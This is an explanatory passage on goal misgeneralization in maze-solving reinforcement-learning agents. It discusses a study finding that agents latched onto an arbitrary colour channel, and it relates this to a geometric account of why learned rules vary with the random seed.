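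In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They found that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels (the red, green or blue values of its pixels). The choice of channel was arbitrary, and agents' preferences could change with the random seed alone.

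The maze agents were less consistent than Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers, all 100 of which favoured colour on the DSprites images. This difference is compatible with the geometric account. If two channels identify the goal equally well, the rules that use them are about equally simple, and their solutions might fill similar volumes of parameter space. Which rule an agent learns would then depend on chance, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiment with equally complex cues. The maze study recorded the agents' behaviour but did not measure those volumes.

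"Colour" may also be too broad a description of the cue. An agent that reads only the green channel could treat yellow, green and white as the same colour, because all three can have the same green value.
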